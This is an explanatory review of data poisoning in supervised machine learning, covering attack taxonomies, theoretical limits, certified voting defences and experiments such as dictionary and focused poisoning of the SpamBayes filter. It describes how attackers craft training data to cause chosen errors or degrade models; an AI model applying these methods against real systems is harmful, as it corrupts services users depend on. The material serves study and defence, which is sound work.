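# Poisoned models in supervised learning: attacker-chosen errors and loss of availability

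## What a poisoned model is and how its failures are classified

A poisoned model is a machine-learning model whose training data or training process an attacker has manipulated. The harm appears later, when people use the model, and takes two broad forms. In an integrity violation, the model gives outputs that serve the attacker but otherwise works normally. For example, a malware scanner passes one particular program but classifies every other file as before. In an availability violation, the model or its training degrades until legitimate users can no longer rely on it, because it makes too many mistakes or has become too slow or expensive to run.

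*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. The attack targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since studied poisoning in spam filters, malware detectors, medical and financial data, and images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that the vast majority deal with supervised image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes.

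### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised learning fits a model to labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as an email or a photograph, with a label y, such as "spam" or "stop sign". The model is a function h with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters θ, and training means finding good values for them. A loss function measures each mistake. It is at or near zero when the prediction matches the label and grows as the prediction gets worse; Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the squared error, (h(x) − y)², as a common choice. Training then looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all n examples:

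L(θ) = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n)

Each example contributes one term to that sum, and the standard procedure treats planted examples the same way as legitimate ones. An attacker who supplies some of the examples therefore chooses part of the function that training minimises.

Neural networks have no formula for the best parameters, so training approaches them in small steps. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss rises, and a step the opposite way lowers it. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would cost too much. Practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent: they shuffle the examples, cut them into small batches, and take one step per batch,

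θ(next) = θ(current) − η × gradient of the average loss on this batch,

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, point out what this shortcut assumes. The batch gradient matches the full gradient only on average, over random draws, and any single batch can be far off. The method depends on random order, yet in practice people rarely check that the order is random.

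To find out whether a model has learned anything general, its makers hold back a separate test set and measure the model's accuracy, the share of those items that it classifies correctly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, stress two weaknesses in this procedure that matter for poisoning. First, it assumes that the training data, the test data and the data the model will receive in use all come from the same source, and an attacker who plants examples breaks that assumption. Second, accuracy is an average, so a model can score very well and still be badly wrong in a rare region of its input space, where hardly any test items fall. An attacker who wants only one particular mistake can hide it in such a region.

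### Three ways into the training

Papernot and colleagues distinguish three ways an attacker can alter a model during training. The first is injection, which means adding examples to the training set. The attacker doesn't need to break in if the victim gathers data from outsiders. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who plans an advertising campaign and first sends harmless messages made up of the advertisement's words in a different order. The filter retrains on recent mail, learns to associate those words with legitimate messages, and later lets the advertisement through. Some services also let outsiders supply labels. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or dispute its classification of a file they had submitted. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González,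 Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that a hostile user could degrade the detector's performance by submitting false corrections.

Modification means changing the inputs, the labels or both in examples that are already in the training set. It requires more access than injection because the attacker must reach the stored data.

Logic corruption tampers with the learning procedure rather than the training examples, for instance by changing the order of the data, the starting weights or the training code. Papernot and colleagues consider an attacker with this power very hard to defend against. Inspecting the training set does not reveal the attack. In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, every example is genuine and correctly labelled, and only the order differs from what the victim expects. The malicious code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software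 that fetches data for training.

How the victim trains the model determines which of these routes are open. Cinà and colleagues separate three situations. The victim may train from scratch on data gathered from outside, fine-tune a model that someone else has trained by adapting it with a smaller set of new examples, or hand the whole job to a contractor. The third situation gives the attacker the most power, because a dishonest contractor controls everything and the victim sees only the finished model. But the victim can still measure accuracy on held-back data, so a contractor who delivered a visibly inaccurate model would soon lose the customer.

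Attackers also face limits on which labels they can set and how much data they can control. In malware detection, antivirus engines or human analysts often assign the labels, so the attacker controls the file but not its label. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning, and the altered example carries a label that still looks correct to a person. The poisoning budget, written ε, is the share of the training set that the attacker controls, and interpreting it requires knowing the denominator. An attacker who adds 100 examples to 1,000 clean ones has a budget of 10% measured against the clean set and 9.1% measured against the whole set. With 1,000 added examples, the two figures are 100% and 50%.

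Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input without changing the model, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph so that an unpoisoned classifier misreads it. Older papers call poisoning "causative" and evasion "exploratory". Backdoor attacks combine the two kinds of access. The attacker plants training examples that contain a small pattern, called the trigger, and later adds the same pattern to any input the model is meant to get wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training and test data. Backdoors still count as poisoning because the model learns its response to the trigger from tampered training data.

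### What the attacker knows

An attack's apparent danger in a paper depends heavily on what the experimenters allow the attacker to know. Muñoz-González and colleagues list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features (the measurements the model takes as input), the learning algorithm together with its loss, and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but researchers use this setting to find out how bad the damage could get and to test whether a defence works against an attacker who has studied it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, and NIST calls the wide range of cases in between grey-box.

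An attacker who lacks one of the four pieces can often build a substitute. If the training data are secret, the attacker collects similar data and trains a model on those. If the algorithm is secret but the data are public, the attacker trains a different algorithm on the public data. The attacker then works out the poisons against this surrogate model, where everything is visible, and counts on their having a similar effect on the real target. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning so far has relied on surrogates. Refining the attack by repeatedly querying the target is common in evasion but rare in poisoning. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs that the model should get wrong, which earlier lists left out. Some attacks need this knowledge, and an attacker shouldn't expect poisons built around one photograph to work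 on another photograph of the same object.

"Black-box" describes only what an attacker knows, so a black-box attacker can still have a lot of control over training. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the black-box attacker cannot see the victim's model and has never seen its data before. But this attacker sits inside the data pipeline, sees every batch, trains a surrogate model on the same batches and decides what the victim receives next. Shumailov and colleagues call their threat model one of the strongest in the literature.

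### Three axes for describing a failure

The terms for describing these failures come from computer security, where classifiers mostly had two classes, such as spam or not spam and intrusion or not, so a given item could be misclassified in only one way. Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the scheme to any number of classes, and their version has three axes.

Security violation is the kind of harm an attack causes. An attack violates integrity if it gets malicious activity past the system without disturbing normal operation, availability if it makes normal operation break down, and privacy if it extracts confidential information. Attack specificity ranges from targeted attacks, which affect a particular set of inputs or a particular user, to indiscriminate attacks, which can affect any input or user. Error specificity is whether the attacker wants an input assigned to one particular wrong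 class (error-specific) or to any wrong class (error-generic).

The difference between specific and generic errors has a precise form. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons and V a set of clean validation examples on which the attacker judges success. The error-generic attacker solves

choose P to maximise the loss on V of the model θ*, where θ* minimises the training loss on D and P together.

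This is a bilevel optimisation problem, one optimisation inside another, because each candidate set of poisons leads to a different trained model. The error-specific attacker keeps the inner problem but changes the outer one. The attacker makes a copy of V, called V′, with the same inputs but with the labels the attacker wants the model to give, and then chooses P to *minimise* the loss on V′. For an integrity violation, only a few labels in V′ change, so minimising the loss also favours poisons that keep the model accurate on the other inputs. By changing a large share of the labels, the attacker can use the same formula to cause a loss of availability with chosen errors.

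An error-specific attack can therefore violate integrity or availability, as Muñoz-González and colleagues state. People often miss this because they assume that an attacker who picks the wrong answer wants to go unnoticed. The example below shows why that doesn't follow. It uses a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, and a test set of 100 items from each. Before any attack, the classifier gets 90 items right in every class, and its errors split evenly between the other two classes. Each cell gives the number of items that the model labels A, B and C, in that order.

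| Model | 100 true As | 100 true Bs | 100 true Cs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 90 / 5 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 270/300 (90.0%) |
| One chosen A becomes B | 89 / 6 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 269/300 (89.7%) |
| Fifty As become B | 40 / 55 / 5 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 220/300 (73.3%) |
| Every class degrades | 60 / 20 / 20 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 180/300 (60.0%) |

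An attack that makes the model classify one chosen A as a B is targeted and error-specific, and it violates integrity. Nobody would notice it from the accuracy, because it changes the number of correct answers by one, and on a test set of this size that number varies by about five from one sample to the next by chance.

If the number of correctly labelled As falls from 90 to 40 and all 50 new errors go to B, the attack is just as error-specific, but the model is no longer useful for As. It also becomes less reliable for people who only care about Bs. The untampered model labelled 100 items B and was right about 90 of them. The poisoned model labels 150 items B and is right about the same 90, so a B label is now correct 60% of the time, down from 90%. This is an error-specific availability violation. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried an attack with this kind of chosen error on handwritten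 digits, aiming to make the model label 8s as 3s.

If every class falls to 60 correct predictions and the errors are spread across the other classes, the attack is an error-generic availability violation. NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches availability poisoning, and a clean test set would immediately reveal both of the larger failures in the table.

The definitions set no threshold at which an integrity violation becomes an availability violation, and the classification can depend on which users are considered. If all the A items belong to one customer and the model gets only 40 of 100 correct, that customer has lost the service, while results for other customers' items are unchanged. Barreno and colleagues allowed for this case in 2006, when they described a targeted availability attack as one that makes a system unusable for a single person or service. Low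 overall accuracy is therefore a common sign of an availability violation, but not part of its definition.

In the scheme above, "targeted" refers to the choice of victims, but other authors use it for the choice of wrong answer. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) defines a targeted attack as one that pushes predictions into a specific category. By that definition, turning the fifty As into Bs is a targeted attack, whoever they belong to. Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced the term "error specificity" partly to avoid this confusion.

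### The dispute over "availability"

The meaning of "availability" is even less settled, and has been from the beginning. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called an attack an availability attack if it caused so many errors of both kinds, missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system became effectively unusable. In 2010, Barreno and largely the same colleagues tied the terms to the direction of the error. In that version, integrity attacks work through false negatives (hostile items that the filter accepts), and availability attacks deny service, usually through false positives (legitimate items that it blocks). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives both definitions within a few lines of each other. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) defines an availability violation as one that denies legitimate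 users the service, which it can do by misclassifying their samples as malicious.

The 2010 definition works well for a spam filter. A spammer wants false negatives, while a merchant trying to block a rival's orders wants false positives, and the two goals have different victims. The goals can still overlap because, as Huang and colleagues point out, a user whose filter blocks too much legitimate mail will probably switch it off and then see all the spam. The definition doesn't help classify errors among three or more ordinary classes, since mistaking a cat for a dog is neither a false alarm nor a missed attack. Barreno and colleagues therefore restricted their 2010 analysis to two classes and left the extension to later work.

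Later authors treat availability differently. Papernot and colleagues think it is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system around the model. They list reduced quality, speed and access as symptoms of lost availability, but discuss accuracy-lowering poisoning under integrity. Shumailov and colleagues also count lost accuracy as an integrity failure. They define availability as the time and effort that training takes, so a pure availability attack slows training without otherwise disrupting it. They concede that availability could also be defined as the model's ability to reach its original accuracy. In their introduction, they class wiping out a model's learning progress as an availability failure, but they report it again in their integrity experiments.

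The survey literature has mostly settled on the opposite convention. Cinà and colleagues equate indiscriminate poisoning with availability. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does the same, using "untargeted", "indiscriminate" and "availability" as names for one category. This is convenient, but it combines three independent axes into one and leaves no obvious place for the fifty As that become Bs. Qiu classifies several attacks on general accuracy as integrity attacks. One of them is the attack by Battista Biggio's group on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, which Cinà and colleagues and NIST both treat as an availability attack. Counts of "integrity attacks" from these surveys are therefore not comparable.

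NIST's current wording is broader. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as interference with other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and an integrity violation as interference that makes the system produce predictions in line with the attacker's objective. "Reliable" covers lost accuracy, and "timely" covers attacks on speed and energy use, which the taxonomy also lists under availability. The taxonomy's section on availability poisoning still includes attacks meant to stop monitoring systems in industrial plants from detecting real intrusions, which would have been integrity violations under the 2010 definition.

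A classification that covered only wrong answers would leave out attacks that slow a model down. Cinà and colleagues describe one such attack, sponge poisoning, which increases the time a model takes to produce each prediction. A dishonest contractor could deliver a model poisoned this way that passes the customer's accuracy test but makes the service too slow to use.

From here on, "availability violation" covers both a general loss of accuracy and an increase in the time or resources needed to train or use a model. The first is measured by accuracy on clean test data, and the second by time, energy or number of training steps. An attack can cause either without the other. Shumailov and colleagues report accuracy losses under integrity, but those losses count here as availability violations. The backdoors they plant by reordering data are still integrity violations.

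## What theory proves about poisoned training data

### A limit on overall accuracy

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, studied a learner that must separate two classes while an adversary corrupts part of its data. Each time the learner asks for an example, there is a fixed probability β that the adversary supplies it. The adversary may choose any input, knows the true rule and can watch the learner's computation. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on each class is below α, whatever the true rule is and however the inputs are distributed. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

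β < α / (1 + α).

For an error of 10%, β, the planted share of the whole training set, must stay below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. As a ratio of planted to clean examples, the limit is α, here 10%, so ten planted examples for every hundred clean ones are already too many.

The proof constructs two situations that give the learner the same data. Take four inputs, u, v, w and x. Under rule 1, u and v are positive and the other two are negative. Under rule 2, v and w are positive and the other two are negative, so the rules disagree only on u and w. Suppose the learner receives 1,100 examples labelled positive, of which the adversary supplied 100. If rule 1 is true, the genuine examples are 900 copies of v and 100 of u, and the adversary adds 100 copies of w. If rule 2 is true, the genuine examples are 900 copies of v and 100 of w, and the adversary adds 100 copies of u. Either way, the learner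 sees 900 copies of v and 100 each of u and w. The adversary treats the negative examples in the same way, with x as the common input. The learner can't tell which rule is true, and if it's wrong about u or w, it misclassifies 10% of a class. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

The limit holds for any hypothesis class (the set of rules the learner may choose from) that contains two rules related in this way, and nearly all classes of practical interest do. It is also close to the best possible. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can succeed when β is below α/4 by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample, though finding that rule may take an exhaustive search. Learning takes more data as β nears the limit. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence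 of noise* (1999) that when β is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures the complexity of the hypothesis class. With α at 10%, the first term is 1,000 when Δ is one percentage point and 4,000 when it is half a point, leaving out constants and logarithms.

In Kearns and Li's basic model, chance decides which examples the adversary can corrupt, but an attacker with access to stored data can choose them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two cases. For a learner with unlimited computing time, the choice makes little difference, and the best achievable error is proportional to the corrupted share in both cases. The same is nearly true of efficient learners that must handle every distribution of inputs. For efficient learners designed for one fixed distribution, however, the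 gap can be arbitrarily large. Some classes of functions can be learned efficiently at a given rate of corruption when chance picks the examples. When the attacker picks them, a small fraction of that rate keeps every efficient learner below 51% accuracy. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

### Attacks on one known input

An attacker who wants one particular mistake can do better than these limits suggest. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) let the attacker see both the training set and the test input before changing up to b of the n training examples. They count an input as an error if any such change makes the learner misclassify it. Because the attacker can make different changes for each input, an error of 5% means that 5% of inputs are open to attack, though there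 may not be a single poisoned model that misclassifies them all.

Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible if the number of poisoned examples, b, grows more slowly than the size of the training set, n, for example like the square root of n. In their simplest argument, the learner trains on a small random sample of its data. With a million examples and 100 poisons, a sample of 100 contains a poison at most 1% of the time, and as n grows the learner can use larger samples at even lower risk. This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample. Against an attacker who can, Gao and colleagues train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. They also showed, for a class of linear classifiers, that the guarantee fails if b is a fixed share of n, and that the attacker can then potentially drive the expected error to one.

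The error that a targeted attack can force depends on the hypothesis class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs, d, that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who replaces a share ε of the training set. They proved that when some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error under a targeted attack is proportional to εd, up to a constant factor. Their lower bound is εd/32 and their upper bound is 42εd, so if the attacker replaces 0.1% of the training set and the VC dimension is 10, the best achievable error could be anywhere from 0.03% to 42%.

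The factor d arises because the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on one input. Suppose an attacker can relabel 100 of 10,000 training examples. One common input makes up 95% of the data, and ten rare inputs with unrelated labels make up 0.5% each, or about 50 examples each. The learner predicts the majority label for each input, so 26 changes are enough to flip its prediction on a rare input. An attacker who doesn't know the test input can flip the predictions on three of the ten, which gives an error of 1.5%. An attacker who knows the test input can flip the prediction on whichever of the ten it is, so all ten are vulnerable and the error is 5%. With twenty rare inputs of the same frequency, the error rises to 10% if the attacker knows the test input but stays at 1.5% otherwise.

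This is a simplified form of the construction that Hanneke and colleagues use for their lower bound. The attacker has enough budget to relabel all 50 copies, after which the data contain no information about the true label, so any learner can only guess.

The attacker's advantage is larger when no rule fits the data perfectly, and real data rarely allow a perfect rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the error in excess of the best rule's is then about √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. For the same budget ε of 0.1% and VC dimension d of 10, this excess error is about 10%, compared with 1% for the εd rate that applies when a perfect rule exists, ignoring constants in both.

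The square root appears even when the learner only has to predict a biased coin from past tosses. A good learner must switch from predicting tails to predicting heads as the chance of heads rises from √ε below one half to √ε above it. An attacker who alters a share ε of the tosses can shift the apparent bias by ε. It takes about 1/√ε such shifts to cross the range where the learner switches, so at least one of them must change the prediction with a probability of about √ε. The attacker sets the coin's bias where that shift occurs.

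The learner has to randomise to reach this rate. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. Chornomaz and colleagues describe that result as an error close to one, which matches the theorem only when the best rule is wrong about half the time. Their learner picks a rule at random, favouring those with few training errors, and its guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the random bits.

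### Which parameters an attacker can reach

The learning bounds concern the worst possible data. For a given clean dataset, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which parameters an attacker could make training produce. Training can settle at parameters θ only if the average gradient there is zero, so the poisons must cancel the pull of the clean data:

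(average clean gradient) + ε × (average poison gradient) = 0.

In this equation ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples.

For logistic regression, a standard linear model for two classes, this condition gives a minimum budget. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and let t = y × (θ·x). This margin is positive when the model classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient is −y·x/(1 + e^t). Taking the inner product with θ gives one number per example:

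contribution = −t / (1 + e^t).

Training on an example would shrink θ if the example's contribution is positive and enlarge θ if the contribution is negative. Examples the model gets badly wrong can contribute any positive amount. Negative contributions are limited because the model learns less from an example as its confidence in the right answer grows. The lowest possible contribution is about −0.278, at a margin of 1.278, and by a margin of 10 the contribution is almost zero.

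Suppose that at the attacker's chosen θ the clean data contribute +0.01 on average. The poisons must supply −0.01 in total, and each can give at most −0.278, so

ε ≥ 0.01 / 0.278 ≈ 3.6%.

The threshold is 36 poisons for every 1,000 clean examples, or 3.5% of the whole set. No choice of poisons can reach the target with a smaller share, even with inputs that could never occur in practice. If the clean contribution is negative, the threshold is zero, because poisons with large positive contributions can balance it at any budget. In linear regression with squared error, an attacker can reach any target with any positive budget.

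With c classes and cross-entropy loss, the constant 0.278 becomes W((c − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of z·e^z. For ten classes the constant is about 1.10, so a clean contribution of 0.01 requires a budget of only 0.9%. For two classes, an attacker who is allowed any inputs can reach the target once the budget passes the threshold. For more classes, passing the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient, because Lu and colleagues derive it by reducing a matrix equation to a single number. They also use the threshold to predict which attacks will succeed, but mostly with the two-class constant, which isn't a proved limit for ten classes.

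The bound rules out one set of parameters at a time. An attacker who only wants poor accuracy can look for the harmful parameters with the lowest threshold, so proving a dataset safe would mean checking every harmful set of parameters.

### Guarantees from voting

In 2021 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that guarantees individual predictions without filtering out poisoned examples. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups by its content alone, so adding an example never moves another. The defender trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every input. Adding one example therefore changes only one group and at most one vote on each input.

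Suppose that 100 models vote on a picture, with 70 choosing "stop sign", 18 choosing "speed limit" and 12 choosing other classes. Each vote that an attacker moves from "stop sign" to "speed limit" narrows the lead of 52 by two. If the attacker adds 25 examples, enough to move 25 votes, "stop sign" still wins by 45 to 43. A 26th could produce a tie. Hanneke and colleagues state the same rule as half the lead minus one. An error-specific attacker who wanted the models to elect a class with only five votes would need at least 33 examples.

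A defender would apply the guarantee in reverse, to a training set that may already contain poisons. If the observed count is 70 to 18, removing up to 25 poisons would not have changed the answer, though the answer could still be wrong. If the attacker instead swaps existing examples for ones with different content, the same lead covers only 12 swaps, because each swap can affect two groups.

The drawback is that each model trains on little data, because withstanding b added examples takes at least 2b + 1 models. If b is 1% of the training set, each model has fewer than 50 examples on average, however large the whole set is. Extra data then allows more models without making any of them better, which is why an attack that grows in proportion to the data is so damaging. Hanneke and colleagues get their upper bound from this construction. They give each model about 1/(7ε) examples, which keeps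 its average error below about 7εd. The attacker can reach at most a sixth of the models, so the vote is still correct on any input that fewer than a sixth of the models would get wrong when trained on clean data. That condition fails for at most a fraction 6 × 7εd = 42εd of the inputs.

Lu and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Splitting the data among 1,200 convolutional networks, a type of neural network designed for images, lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5% and certified 47.2% of the test images against poisons equal to 0.8% of the clean set. With 3,000 networks, each trained on 20 images or fewer, clean accuracy fell to 93.2% and the certified share rose to 50.0%. The table compares the defence with an undefended model under Lu and colleagues' own attack. The figures for accuracy under attack are clean accuracy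 minus the reported drops.

| Model | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | 1,200 voters, clean | 1,200 voters, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

Voting helped logistic regression, but both neural networks were more accurate under attack without it. Voting does, however, protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The undefended network's 96.36% accuracy applies to only one attack, and a better attack could lower it.

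Later work builds on this voting method. If the attacker can change only labels, the inputs can be trusted, so Levine and Feizi's variant for this case groups the examples without using the labels and lets every model use features learned from all the inputs. Counting votes still understates the protection, because it assumes that one changed label is always enough to flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) therefore seeks the exact number of label changes that a prediction can withstand. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked items, where the examples are not independent. Its method separates data known to be clean from data that may be poisoned, and divides only the latter among the voting models.

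Other certificates apply to a single, undivided model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who may alter a small number of examples by any amount. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives sound and complete certificates for standard training, so a failure to certify means that a successful attack exists. This method requires solving a mixed-integer program, and the solving time can grow very quickly with the program's size.

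### Changing labels for a linear classifier

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how many wrong labels it would take to change one particular decision. The attacker can change labels but not inputs, and knows only that the victim will train a linear classifier. The paper defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must be changed so that some linear classifier fits every label in the altered set and also gives the target input the attacker's label.

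Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every dataset unless P = NP. The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link, and turns the network into a training set. Each node becomes a negative example and each link a positive one. To give the target the label they want, the attacker must relabel at least one end of every link. This hardness gives a defender little protection, since an attacker doesn't need the smallest possible set of changes.

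Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the label the attacker wants, train an ordinary linear classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to about 32%, for loan applications. Changing just two of about 1,400 labels was enough to get one handwritten 0 classified as a 4. The lower bounds were far weaker, averaging less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets. For census records, the lower bound averaged 87 labels and the upper bound 2,542, out of 80,136.

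The definition makes it hard to tell from these numbers how many labels an attacker would need to change. It counts every training label that the new classifier gets wrong, including those that any linear classifier would get wrong without an attack. On noisy data, such as the tweets where the upper bound averaged 24% of the labels, many of the counted labels may reflect ordinary errors, and a real attack could need far fewer changes. On other datasets, the upper bound was too low for the attack to work reliably. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels counted in the upper bound and retrained, the target received the wanted label almost every time on the tweets but only 33% of the time on the census data and 17% on the digits. A suitable classifier existed in every case, but training often produced a different one.

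### What carries over to deep networks

The learning bounds describe the worst distribution of data for a given class of rules, and photographs or emails may be much easier to learn from. The bounds are also uninformative for large neural networks. Such a network can often fit any labels on its training set, even random ones, so its VC dimension d is at least n. Poisoning a single example gives ε = 1/n, so εd is already 1 or more, and any network satisfies an upper bound on error of 100% or more. This doesn't show that one example is enough to break a real network. In experiments, Gao and colleagues did find that convolutional networks were more accurate than simpler models but also more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. They suggest that an attacker can more easily cause an error at a single point in models that fit their training data more closely.

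The learners and attackers in the proofs also differ from real ones. Kearns and Li's near-optimal learner may search every rule in its class, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent, and the bounds do not describe the models this produces. The attacker in Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound relabels copies of the target, which a clean-label attacker could not do. These bounds cover only two classes, so they cannot distinguish error-specific from error-generic attacks.

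Lu and colleagues' threshold extends to neural networks, but only as a necessary condition. It applies to the last layer, and the poisons must also balance the gradients of all earlier layers. Even if they do, training may never reach the point where every gradient vanishes.

The voting guarantee holds for any kind of model, from linear models to deep networks. It assumes that each training example influences only one model and that the defender's own code groups the examples and trains the models. An attacker who can corrupt that code can alter every vote. All of these results concern wrong predictions, so none limits how much an attacker can slow a model down.

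## Experiments on small models: computing the most damaging training points

### Two attacks on a spam filter

The theorems describe what an attacker could do in the worst case. To find out how poisoning affects a particular program, researchers have to build the poisons and train the program on them. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this with SpamBayes, an open-source filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times.

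SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, known as ham. If s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h(w) is the share of ham messages that do, the score is

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w)),

with an adjustment that pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default. The filter then combines the most telling scores in a message, at most 150 of them, into one number between 0 and 1. By default it labels the message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

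Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of some messages but not the headers, and that the victim would train on all of these messages as spam. The messages are unwanted mail, so the spam label is correct and the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any labels.

In the dictionary attack, each message contains a whole dictionary. Suppose the victim has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in one spam message and 20 legitimate ones. Its score, ignoring the adjustment, is 0.05. After the victim trains on 101 attack messages, the score rises to 0.83. The score of a common word that appears in 50 spam and 500 legitimate messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Most of the damage therefore comes through the less common words in legitimate mail.

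The experiments used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a corpus based on the emails of the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words of an English dictionary. Another, which did more harm, used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet postings, including slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point.

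The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 Usenet messages, 2% of the training set, contain about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attacker therefore supplied about 86% of the words in the poisoned set. A defender who checked message length would notice this at once, though Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

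The focused attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor's products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen target messages and an inbox of 5,000 emails. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of each target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. They describe the 300 messages as 16% of the training emails, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

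Nelson and colleagues call both attacks availability attacks because both block legitimate mail. Under the definitions used here, the dictionary attack violates availability, but the focused attack violates integrity because the filter still works normally for other mail.

The first of two defences they tried, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, compares the errors on 50 others, and repeats this for five random draws. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary ones. RONI could not detect the focused attack, because that attack targets a message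 that has not arrived yet and so is not among the 50.

The second defence resets the thresholds for spam and ham after training, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises all scores but leaves spam ranked above ham. This stopped the filter from labelling ham as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, the filter labelled almost all real spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

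### Poisoning as one optimisation inside another

Nelson and colleagues worked out the best attack on SpamBayes by reasoning alone. Adding a word to an attack message hardly affects the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the spam score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every word, while one who knows the target message needs to include only the words in that message.

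In most other classifiers, every training example affects the same parameters, so the attacker has to search for effective poisons. This search is the bilevel problem introduced earlier, in which an error-generic attacker maximises the validation loss on the true labels and an error-specific attacker minimises the loss on labels they choose. θ*(x) denotes the parameters that training produces when the poison is x.

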